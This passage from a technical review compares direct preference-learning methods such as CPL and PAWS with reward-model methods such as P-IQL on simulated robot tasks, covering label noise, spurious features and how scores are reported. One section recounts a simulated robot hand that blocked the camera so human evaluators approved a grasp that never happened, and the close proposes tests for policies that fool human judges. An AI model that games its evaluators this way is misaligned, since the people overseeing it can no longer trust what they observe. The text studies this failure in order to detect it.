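### People who don't know the best behaviour

Both CPL and PPL measure regret against an optimal policy. Assmus and colleagues object that the person choosing may not know what that policy is and so cannot estimate the regret. Their preference model requires the person only to guess how the policy on screen will continue. Knox and colleagues accept that their assumption that people choose by regret is weaker where people have little expertise. They designed the delivery map so that bad driving was easy to recognise but the best route was hard to find from most positions. Regret still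 predicted choices better than partial return did.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* describes a related problem. People judge an unfinished attempt by imagining how it will continue, and a pessimistic guess can reverse their preference. Suppose people wrongly believe that a blocked corridor is open, and prefer clips in which a robot heads for it. CPL would learn to enter the corridor. A reward model fitted to those choices would also reward heading there, so removing the reward model would not help. If people instead judged only the progress they saw in each clip, a method that fits a reward model and then trains a policy could still learn from recorded transitions that the corridor is blocked, whereas CPL doesn't learn from transitions outside the comparisons. This argument is also an inference.

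### Comparisons that favour the wrong feature

Mistakes can remain even if everyone judges correctly and the learner assumes the right formula. Besides the Reacher and feeding tasks, Tien and colleagues studied a simulated robot that scratches an itch on a person's arm. The reward model predicted 92.8% of held-out comparisons correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded in only 1.3% of trials, against 97.0% for a policy trained on the true reward. The reward model gave weight to the movements of two joints, and the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

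Adding comparisons, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant inputs did not solve the task, even with error-free labels. Adding an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred greatly improved performance. A scratch depends on contact, force and movement together, and Tien and colleagues suspect that the network instead learned simpler features that correlated with success.

A policy can make this kind of mistake without a learned reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training. Agents trained on the true reward can learn to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

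Direct training could presumably pick up such features too, but it may limit the damage. In the Reacher data, faster movement was slightly correlated with higher reward, and the reward model learned to favour speed. Reinforcement learning then produced a policy that spun ever faster, because this kept raising the score. CPL would make fast movements more likely if they were more common in the preferred clips, but it never rewards new movements for being even faster. The policy could overshoot the recorded speeds, as the mean torque did in the earlier example, so λ or imitation would still be needed. Tien and colleagues tested only explicit rewards, so this milder failure is a plausible but untested prediction.

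Adding a penalty for leaving the data did not help their explicit reward models. The penalty relied on another learned network, and the policy exploited the combined score and performed even worse.

As in the example of gripping glass, an explicit reward model has an advantage when people's preferences depend on information the policy lacks, because the reward model can use that information. In a version of the feeding task, people's preferences depended on whether food stayed on the spoon. Training with a reward model that received information about the food led to 97.3% success. When the reward model lacked that information, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food. A policy trained directly on preferences without observing the food would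 have to treat preferences about spills as noise.

### Labels that are wrong

The simplest labelling error is a label flipped at random. Suppose people prefer the better of two actions 95% of the time, but 20% of all labels are then flipped. The better action now wins only 77% of comparisons. With α = 1, CPL would learn to take it 77% of the time instead of 95%. A policy that simply maximised a learned reward would still choose the better action every time, because the order of the two rewards hasn't changed.

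Random labeling errors can also harm the reward model, because they shrink large differences in reward more than small ones. At the same error rate, a true difference of 10 appears as 1.39 and a difference of 1 appears as 0.57. A serious hazard that should outweigh nine small delays would then outweigh only two. Either method can reduce the problem by including an error rate in the preference formula, as Christiano and colleagues did for their reward model.

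Real mistakes are often less random. A person is more likely to choose wrongly when two clips look alike or when an important detail is hard to see. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated errors whose frequency depends on what the clips show. They flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels for walking and running robots and trained policies with RIME, a method that uses an explicit reward model and treats a label as suspect when it strongly contradicts the model's prediction.

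The table gives the average final return for two of the simulated bodies, over five runs per setting.

| Which labels were wrong | Half-cheetah, 10% wrong | Half-cheetah, 40% wrong | Walker, 10% wrong | Walker, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 652 | 309 | 848 | 120 |
| Similar clips | 585 | 270 | 777 | 360 |
| Clips with close predicted rewards | 550 | 2 | 918 | 113 |
| Similar clips with close predicted rewards | 562 | 0 | 762 | 170 |

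The half-cheetah learned almost nothing when 40% of the labels were wrong and the errors fell where the reward model was least certain. RIME has trouble finding these errors because an uncertain model doesn't strongly contradict either label. The Walker results are less consistent, and many settings varied widely between runs. Across the three bodies, structured errors at the 10% level led to lower returns than random errors in 83% of cases.

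Errors caused by similarity alone were sometimes less harmful than random errors. Li and colleagues explain that similar clips often earn similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm. They saw the same pattern when a small vision-language model labelled pairs for a pole-balancing task. It mislabelled 46% of them, mostly pairs of similar images, and the policy still learned.

None of these experiments used a direct method. CPL has no step for detecting bad labels, but that may matter less than it seems, because RIME, which has one, often did worse than methods without one. In 94% of the half-cheetah cases, RIME was not the best method. Errors on similar clips could harm direct training more than reward learning, since Razin and colleagues found that DPO was most likely to suppress preferred responses when the two responses were similar, though their evidence comes from language models.

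Among the methods Li and colleagues compared, SURF often did worst on the half-cheetah. It uses its reward model to label additional pairs, and they think this may amplify the original mistakes. Direct methods that use a preference predictor, such as DPPO, or CPL when it has few human labels, could spread errors in the same way.

### A robot hand in front of the camera

A policy can also cause people to choose wrongly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Evaluators watching the video approved of the behaviour.

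The robot trained with an explicit reward model, but that model may have correctly predicted that the evaluators would approve of a hand in front of the object. A direct method trained on the same choices would also make that behaviour more likely, and an online method such as SP3O could even discover it on its own. These claims about direct methods are inferences from how they work, since OpenAI's system used a reward model.

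Training on fixed recordings would make a robot less likely to learn to fool evaluators by blocking the camera, because someone would first have to record a robot doing it. This protects P-IQL as well as CPL. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth and see whether the hand had reached the object.

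## What head-to-head comparisons in control measured

Since 2023, several groups have compared direct preference methods with P-IQL and similar baselines on simulated robots. The winner varies with the number of comparisons, the source of the recordings and the group that ran the baseline. These experiments measure which method produces the better policy, but they provide little evidence on whether removing the reward model prevents exploitation, because their main scores reflect each policy's best performance and leave out any later decline.

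### CPL against P-IQL

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six MetaWorld tasks. For each task they took a partly trained policy, added random noise to its actions, recorded 2,500 episodes and sampled clips of 64 steps. They aimed for a 50% success rate, but actual rates ranged from 16% on Button Press to 60% on Drawer Open. A program labelled pairs of clips by regret, estimated from an expert policy's value function. The sparse datasets had 20,000 clips with one pair per clip, and the dense datasets had 2,500 clips with every possible pair.

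When the policies received the positions of the arm and objects as input, CPL beat P-IQL with sparse labels on five of the six tasks, by large margins on Button Press, Bin Picking and Sweep Into. The gap narrowed when the policies received camera images instead. With images, CPL won on four tasks and tied on one with dense labels, and the two methods performed about equally on most tasks with sparse labels. P-IQL improved substantially with images, and Hejna and colleagues suspect this was because they randomly shifted the images during training, which helps P-IQL learn values. If so, some of P-IQL's deficit without images came from learning values poorly rather than from errors in the reward model.

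Tuning may also explain some of the gap. When Hejna and colleagues increased the number of comparisons per clip in a further test with 5,000 clips, CPL improved on every task except Plate Slide, while P-IQL sometimes got worse. On Door Open, P-IQL's reward network reached a loss near zero with 10,000 comparisons, the number they had tuned it for. With eight times as many, the loss ended near 0.16. The network was underfitting its labels, so P-IQL's decline in this test was probably not caused by exploitation.

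PPO had the most opportunity of any baseline to exploit a reward model, because it maximised a learned reward while acting in the simulator. With 3.84 million extra steps, it used 25 times as much data as CPL in the dense setting and 4 times as much in the sparse one, but it didn't consistently beat CPL. Hejna and colleagues spent a lot of time tuning PPO and found it very sensitive to the weight of its KL penalty. They blame unstable KL estimates and noisy gradients over long tasks. Exploitation could produce the same poor results, and telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the learned reward with the success rate.

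With human labels, the results were mixed. The table gives normalised scores on four D4RL datasets, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. The "medium-expert" datasets mix mediocre and expert behaviour, and the "medium-replay" ones include very poor behaviour. Preference Transformer fits a transformer reward model to the comparisons, then runs IQL. It appears twice because An and colleagues also ran it on these datasets when they tested DPPO.

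| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer, run by Hejna and colleagues | Preference Transformer, run by An and colleagues | CPL | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 67.8 | 109.1 | 107.2 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 59.7 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| Walker-medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.8 | 109.2 | 108.6 |
| Walker-medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 43.3 | 48.3 | 50.9 |

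CPL beat P-IQL by 20 points on Hopper-medium-expert and lost by 23 on Walker-medium-replay. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the Walker labels may not follow regret, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance. But DPPO doesn't assume regret, and it scored about as low on that dataset. CPL and DPPO scored within 3 points of each other on all four datasets, and in this test they used the same kind of preference predictor with the same settings. The low Walker score may therefore come from the predictor rather than from CPL's loss.

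The baseline's scores vary by more than the gaps between many of the methods. On Walker-medium-replay, Preference Transformer scored 76.6 in one group's runs and 43.3 in the other's, where the standard deviation across five runs was 39.8. A direct method beats the reward model on this dataset if we use the lower score but clearly loses if we use the higher one.

### Credit for a clip and credit for a step

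Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive recent comparison in *PAWS*, and they favour keeping a separate model but using it differently. They argue that the two-stage pipeline trains its model on whole clips but then relies on the model's scores for single steps. The preference comparisons constrain only the total score for each clip, so the model can divide that total among the steps almost arbitrarily.

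If a preferred clip has two steps and a total advantage of 2, the model could assign 1 to each step, or 5 to one and −3 to the other, and predict the same preference either way. If the algorithm weights each recorded action by the exponential of its own advantage, the first assignment gives both actions a weight of 2.7. The second gives them weights of 148 and 0.05, so the policy copies one action and nearly ignores the other, although nothing in the labels supports treating the two actions differently.

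PAWS (Preference Learning with Advantage-Weighted Segments) avoids this by using only the total. It fits an advantage network to the comparisons with the same kind of formula as CPL, adding up the advantages A(s, a) within each clip to get A(σ). It then trains the policy to imitate every recorded clip, with a weight of

w(σ) = exp(A(σ)/η)

on all the steps of the clip. With η = 1, both actions in the example get a weight of e², or 7.4, however the network divides the total. The weights come from maximising the average clip advantage under a limit on the KL divergence from the recorded clips. A small η concentrates training on a few highly rated clips, and a large η makes PAWS almost the same as plain imitation.

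Setting η by hand is difficult, so PAWS chooses it from the effective sample size,

n = (Σw)² / Σw²

where the sums run over all the clips. Four clips with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If the weights are 4, 2, 1 and 1, it is 64/22 = 2.9, and if one clip has nearly all the weight, it is close to 1. Taranovic and colleagues set it to 10% of the clips for robot-arm tasks and 30% for walking and running. In their tests on three of the arm tasks, 10% worked best with 500 comparisons, but with 50 comparisons a much larger share worked better. A small dataset therefore called for staying closer to the recordings.

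PAWS has an explicit model of advantage but never uses it to score new behaviour. The policy can't raise a clip's weight by acting differently, so PAWS, like DPPO's preference predictor, leaves little room for exploitation during policy training. A wrong advantage estimate can still make the policy copy the wrong recordings.

### Fourteen tasks with few comparisons

Taranovic and colleagues compared PAWS with earlier methods on ten MetaWorld tasks. They drew recordings equally from four stages of an expert policy's training, to imitate human operators of differing skill. On Door Open, for example, the four policies succeeded 2%, 41%, 83% and 100% of the time. The researchers used the best policy's log-probabilities to assign the labels. The table gives average success rates in percent over ten random seeds.

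| Method | Separate model it learns | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| CPL | None | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| CPL (KL) | Reference policy | 42.1 | 67.3 |
| IPL | Q-function and value function | 45.7 | 59.8 |
| P-IQL | Reward, Q-function and value function | 48.9 | 70.7 |
| Preference Transformer | Reward, Q-function and value function | 50.1 | 73.5 |
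| PAWS with a simple network | Advantage | 50.8 | 78.3 |
| PAWS with a transformer | Advantage | 51.6 | 78.2 |

On average across tasks, CPL did worse than imitation with 50 comparisons. With 500, it did better than imitation but still worse than the methods with a reward model. At 500 comparisons, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks, tied on one and lost on five, and it had the highest score of any method on Button Press and Drawer Open.

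The labels were based on the log-probabilities of a good policy, as CPL's preference model assumes, so a wrong preference model is unlikely to explain why CPL fell behind. The small number of comparisons may explain it, since Hejna and colleagues used 10,000 in their sparse datasets. But Cho and colleagues found P-IQL ahead of CPL even with recordings from a single policy, so the number of comparisons is probably not the only reason the rankings differ.

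The experimental setup also favoured PAWS. Taranovic and colleagues ran the baselines with the settings that Hejna and colleagues recommend, which were not tuned for 50 or 500 comparisons. Clips from policies of different skill also tend to be good or bad throughout, which suits a method that gives every step in a clip the same weight. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge this and expect single-step weights to do better on recordings like those in the original CPL tests, where random noise makes some steps in a clip much better than others.

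One of the two versions of PAWS had the highest return on each of four simulated walking and running bodies. With 500 comparisons, CPL scored below imitation on three of the four. It scored well above imitation on Walker, but P-IQL scored about twice as high as CPL there. The results with 50 comparisons were less clear than the paper's summary suggests. For example, on the half-cheetah, PAWS with a simple network scored 810, while imitation scored 1,019.

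No method outperformed the best of the four recorded policies on any of the fourteen tasks. On the arm tasks, the best policies succeeded 95% of the time on average, compared with 51% for all four policies together. The experiment therefore mostly measured how well each method picks out and copies the good recordings. Reward exploitation usually appears when a policy searches for behaviour beyond the recordings, so it had few chances to appear in this test.

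In a small test with human labels, ten people each compared 50 pairs of clips for Button Press and Door Open. PAWS with a simple network succeeded 86.0% of the time on Door Open, compared with 76.9% for Preference Transformer, 73.6% for imitation, 64.0% for P-IQL and 55.6% for CPL. On Button Press, success rates ranged only from 44.7% to 57.2%, and imitation was the only method that PAWS significantly outperformed after correction for multiple comparisons. Imitation had succeeded 48% of the time on Door Open in the main test with 50 comparisons, so the two tests probably differed in more than the source of the labels, and the figures here should be compared only with each other.

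DPPO did far worse than the other methods because Taranovic and colleagues didn't give it the large pool of unlabelled recordings it was designed for. With 500 comparisons, it succeeded 9% of the time on Sweep Into and 1% on Peg Insert Side, and averaged about 14% over the ten tasks. On all four walking and running tasks, its return was below that of the worst policy in the data. These results show that a policy can fail badly without a reward model to exploit, though they aren't a fair test of DPPO. Taranovic and colleagues didn't measure whether the policy had moved to unrecorded actions or had failed to learn.

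### Whether CPL shares the credit problem

To test their explanation, Taranovic and colleagues trained policies with the same advantage networks but weighted each step by its own advantage. With 500 comparisons, average success fell from 78% to 67% for the simple network and to 63% for the transformer. In another test, they kept a network trained on 64-step clips and shortened only the clips used to update the policy. Success fell steadily, from 78.2% at 64 steps to 64.3% at 8.

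They also measured the correlation between each policy's probabilities for the actions in a clip and the expert's ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.22 with whole-clip weights and 0.05 with single-step weights. Whole-clip weights therefore gave the better policy, but even that policy had learned little about which steps mattered.

Taranovic and colleagues write that CPL and other direct methods implicitly avoid the problem of dividing a reward among steps. This is only partly true of CPL. It has no separate model to score single steps, and its updates treat a clip as a whole. Without discounting, each update raises the log-probability of every action in the preferred clip and lowers that of every action in the rejected clip, all with equal strength. But the policy still has to act one step at a time, and CPL's loss depends only on the sum of the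 log-probabilities. Suppose one policy gives the two actions in a clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.28. The clip's score is practically the same under both, but the second policy will often fail to take the second action, which may be the one that grips the handle.

CPL can also discourage correct actions that come before a mistake, a problem PAWS avoids. Suppose a robot reaches correctly for a handle in two clips but slips at the end of one. PAWS imitates both reaches and gives less weight to the clip with the slip. CPL pushes the policy towards the reach in the preferred clip and away from the one in the rejected clip. These pushes cancel if the two clips pass through the same states with the same actions, but if the arm starts in different places, CPL can make the correct reach in the rejected clip less likely.

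Labelling more pairs of the same clips does little to resolve the ambiguity. The dense datasets of Hejna and colleagues had 2,500 clips and about 3.1 million possible pairs, but one score per clip determines the difference for every pair. The labels therefore constrain at most 2,499 independent differences, while the clips contain up to 160,000 steps. CPL's optimality proof avoids the problem only by assuming comparisons between every pair of possible clips. In practice, CPL relies on the network to treat similar states alike, so that an action that appears in many preferred clips becomes more likely overall.

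The experiments don't show how much this hurts CPL's performance. Its 67.6% average is close to the results for single-step weights, but similar averages can have different causes, and Taranovic and colleagues didn't measure how well CPL ranks the steps within a clip.

### Scores from the best moment in training

Both groups report the peak of the learning curve. In the experiments without images, Hejna and colleagues ran 25 test episodes every 5,000 training steps, averaged the results over eight neighbouring checkpoints and all seeds, and took the highest point. Suppose one method's success rate rises from 60% to 80% and then falls to 20%, while another's rises from 60% to 75% and stays there. A table of peaks would rank the first method higher, even though its success rate at the end of training is 20% and the other's is 75%.

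Hejna and colleagues report peak scores because, they say, a fixed stopping point could penalise CPL. Supervised methods like it can easily overfit, while P-IQL often takes much longer to do so. Their procedure assumes that one can stop training before overfitting begins. That is a large assumption here, because stopping at the right moment is itself a remedy for overoptimisation. Reporting peak scores is equivalent to stopping each method at its best point, chosen with the true success rate, which an offline project can't measure without running the robot.

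Hejna and colleagues also plot success against training steps in their appendix, so a reader can look for a decline. But one step of CPL can change the policy by a very different amount than one step of P-IQL.

Taranovic and colleagues followed the same procedure but tested PAWS every 250 steps and the baselines every 5,000, so eight neighbouring checkpoints span about 2,000 steps for PAWS and 40,000 for CPL. A short peak in performance would raise the average much more for PAWS than for CPL. The comparison may still be fair, because PAWS may learn in fewer steps, but the mismatch makes small differences hard to interpret.

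Reporting practice can differ even within one table. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2025) reports final-checkpoint scores for its own method, which learns from true rewards, alongside scores for DPPO, OPPO and Preference Transformer copied from their original papers.

Declines occur in control with either approach, as they did for IPL and for the repaired reward in the glucose simulation. Those results come from different tasks and algorithms, so they don't show which approach declines more.

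### Good policies from wrong rewards

A high score for P-IQL doesn't show that its reward model was right. Li, Misra and Kolobov (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that, on many standard datasets, offline reinforcement learning produces good and safe policies even when every reward is zero or has the wrong sign. They attribute this partly to pessimism, which gives the policy a long-term incentive to stay within the data. The data also matter, because if nearly all the recordings show competent behaviour, a policy that stays within them will be competent too, whatever reward it maximises.

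In the simplest case, if every reward is zero, IQL's Q-values and values are all zero. Every recorded action then has an advantage of zero and the same weight, so the policy imitates the data. A reward with the wrong sign would favour the worst recorded actions, but if leaving the data looks even worse, the policy still has to choose among recorded ways of continuing.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports a similar test of four common offline algorithms on D4RL. Many of them still performed surprisingly well when every reward was zero or equal to the dataset's average. An earlier version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), attributes this to the similarity between many offline algorithms and imitation. In Maze2D, however, performance dropped significantly without a useful reward. The recordings there show an agent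 travelling to randomly chosen places, so copying them doesn't take the agent to any particular goal.

If P-IQL does well on such a dataset, its reward model may still contain serious errors that the data kept the policy from exploiting. If CPL matches it, that doesn't show that CPL has avoided those errors, since both policies may be staying near good recordings. The D4RL walking and running data may be a dataset of this kind. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt found that a method that only estimated the value of the recorded behaviour did about as well on it as one that kept re-estimating values as the policy changed. They conclude that these recordings may be less flawed than researchers had thought.

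The concern applies less to Taranovic and colleagues' arm tasks, whose recordings varied widely in quality. With 500 comparisons, P-IQL did 13 points better than imitation there, so its learned reward must have carried useful information. With 50 comparisons, the advantage was under 3 points.

### A test that could decide the question

A decisive experiment would train both kinds of method on the same clips and labels, in a simulator with a known true reward. The labels and final scores would come from the true reward, but no preference method would train on it or use it to choose a checkpoint. All the policies would have the same network and start from the same imitation policy. The data should resemble Maze2D more than expert recordings, and a run with all rewards set to zero could confirm that the reward matters.

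At least five policies would be needed:

- CPL without a regulariser;
- CPL with λ;
- P-IQL;
- a policy that maximises the same learned reward online, where it has the most freedom to exploit errors;
- a policy that maximises the true reward with the same online algorithm.

The last policy is an experimental control. If it also got worse, the cause would be the reinforcement learning algorithm, not the learned reward.

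Throughout training, the experiment should record the true return, the score each method optimizes, and the divergence from the imitation policy. The policies in the CPL tests choose actions from a normal distribution of fixed width, so the KL divergence in each state is the squared distance between the trained and imitation policies' average actions, divided by twice the variance. It should be averaged over the states that the trained policy visits, because an average over recorded states could miss divergence elsewhere. The share of actions far from any recorded action would show whether probability had moved outside the data.

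Plotting true return against divergence would make a decline visible even if the methods train at different speeds. The same divergence can mean different amounts of optimisation in different methods, so it is more informative to compare how far each method's true return falls from its own peak, and whether the policy's score keeps rising as true return falls.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
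| Online training on the learned reward raises that reward while true return falls, and both versions of CPL level off | Removing the reward model prevents exploitation |
| True return also falls for CPL as it moves towards unrecorded actions | The errors move into the policy |
| CPL falls without λ but levels off with it | Staying near the data matters more than removing the model |
| P-IQL levels off while online training on the same reward falls | The danger comes from searching for new behaviour, and an explicit model can be safe offline |

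The experiment should repeat these runs with few and many comparisons, and with labels based on partial return and labels based on regret, since the published rankings may depend on the number of comparisons or the type of label. It should also include a task with a spurious feature, such as the feeding task of Tien and colleagues, to test whether CPL does less damage than a reward model that learns the same feature.

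An experiment that used labels from a program would still miss behaviour that fools human evaluators. To test for that, people would have to judge videos of the trained policies while the simulator recorded the true return. If their approval of a policy rose as its true return fell, the policy would be exploiting their judgement.
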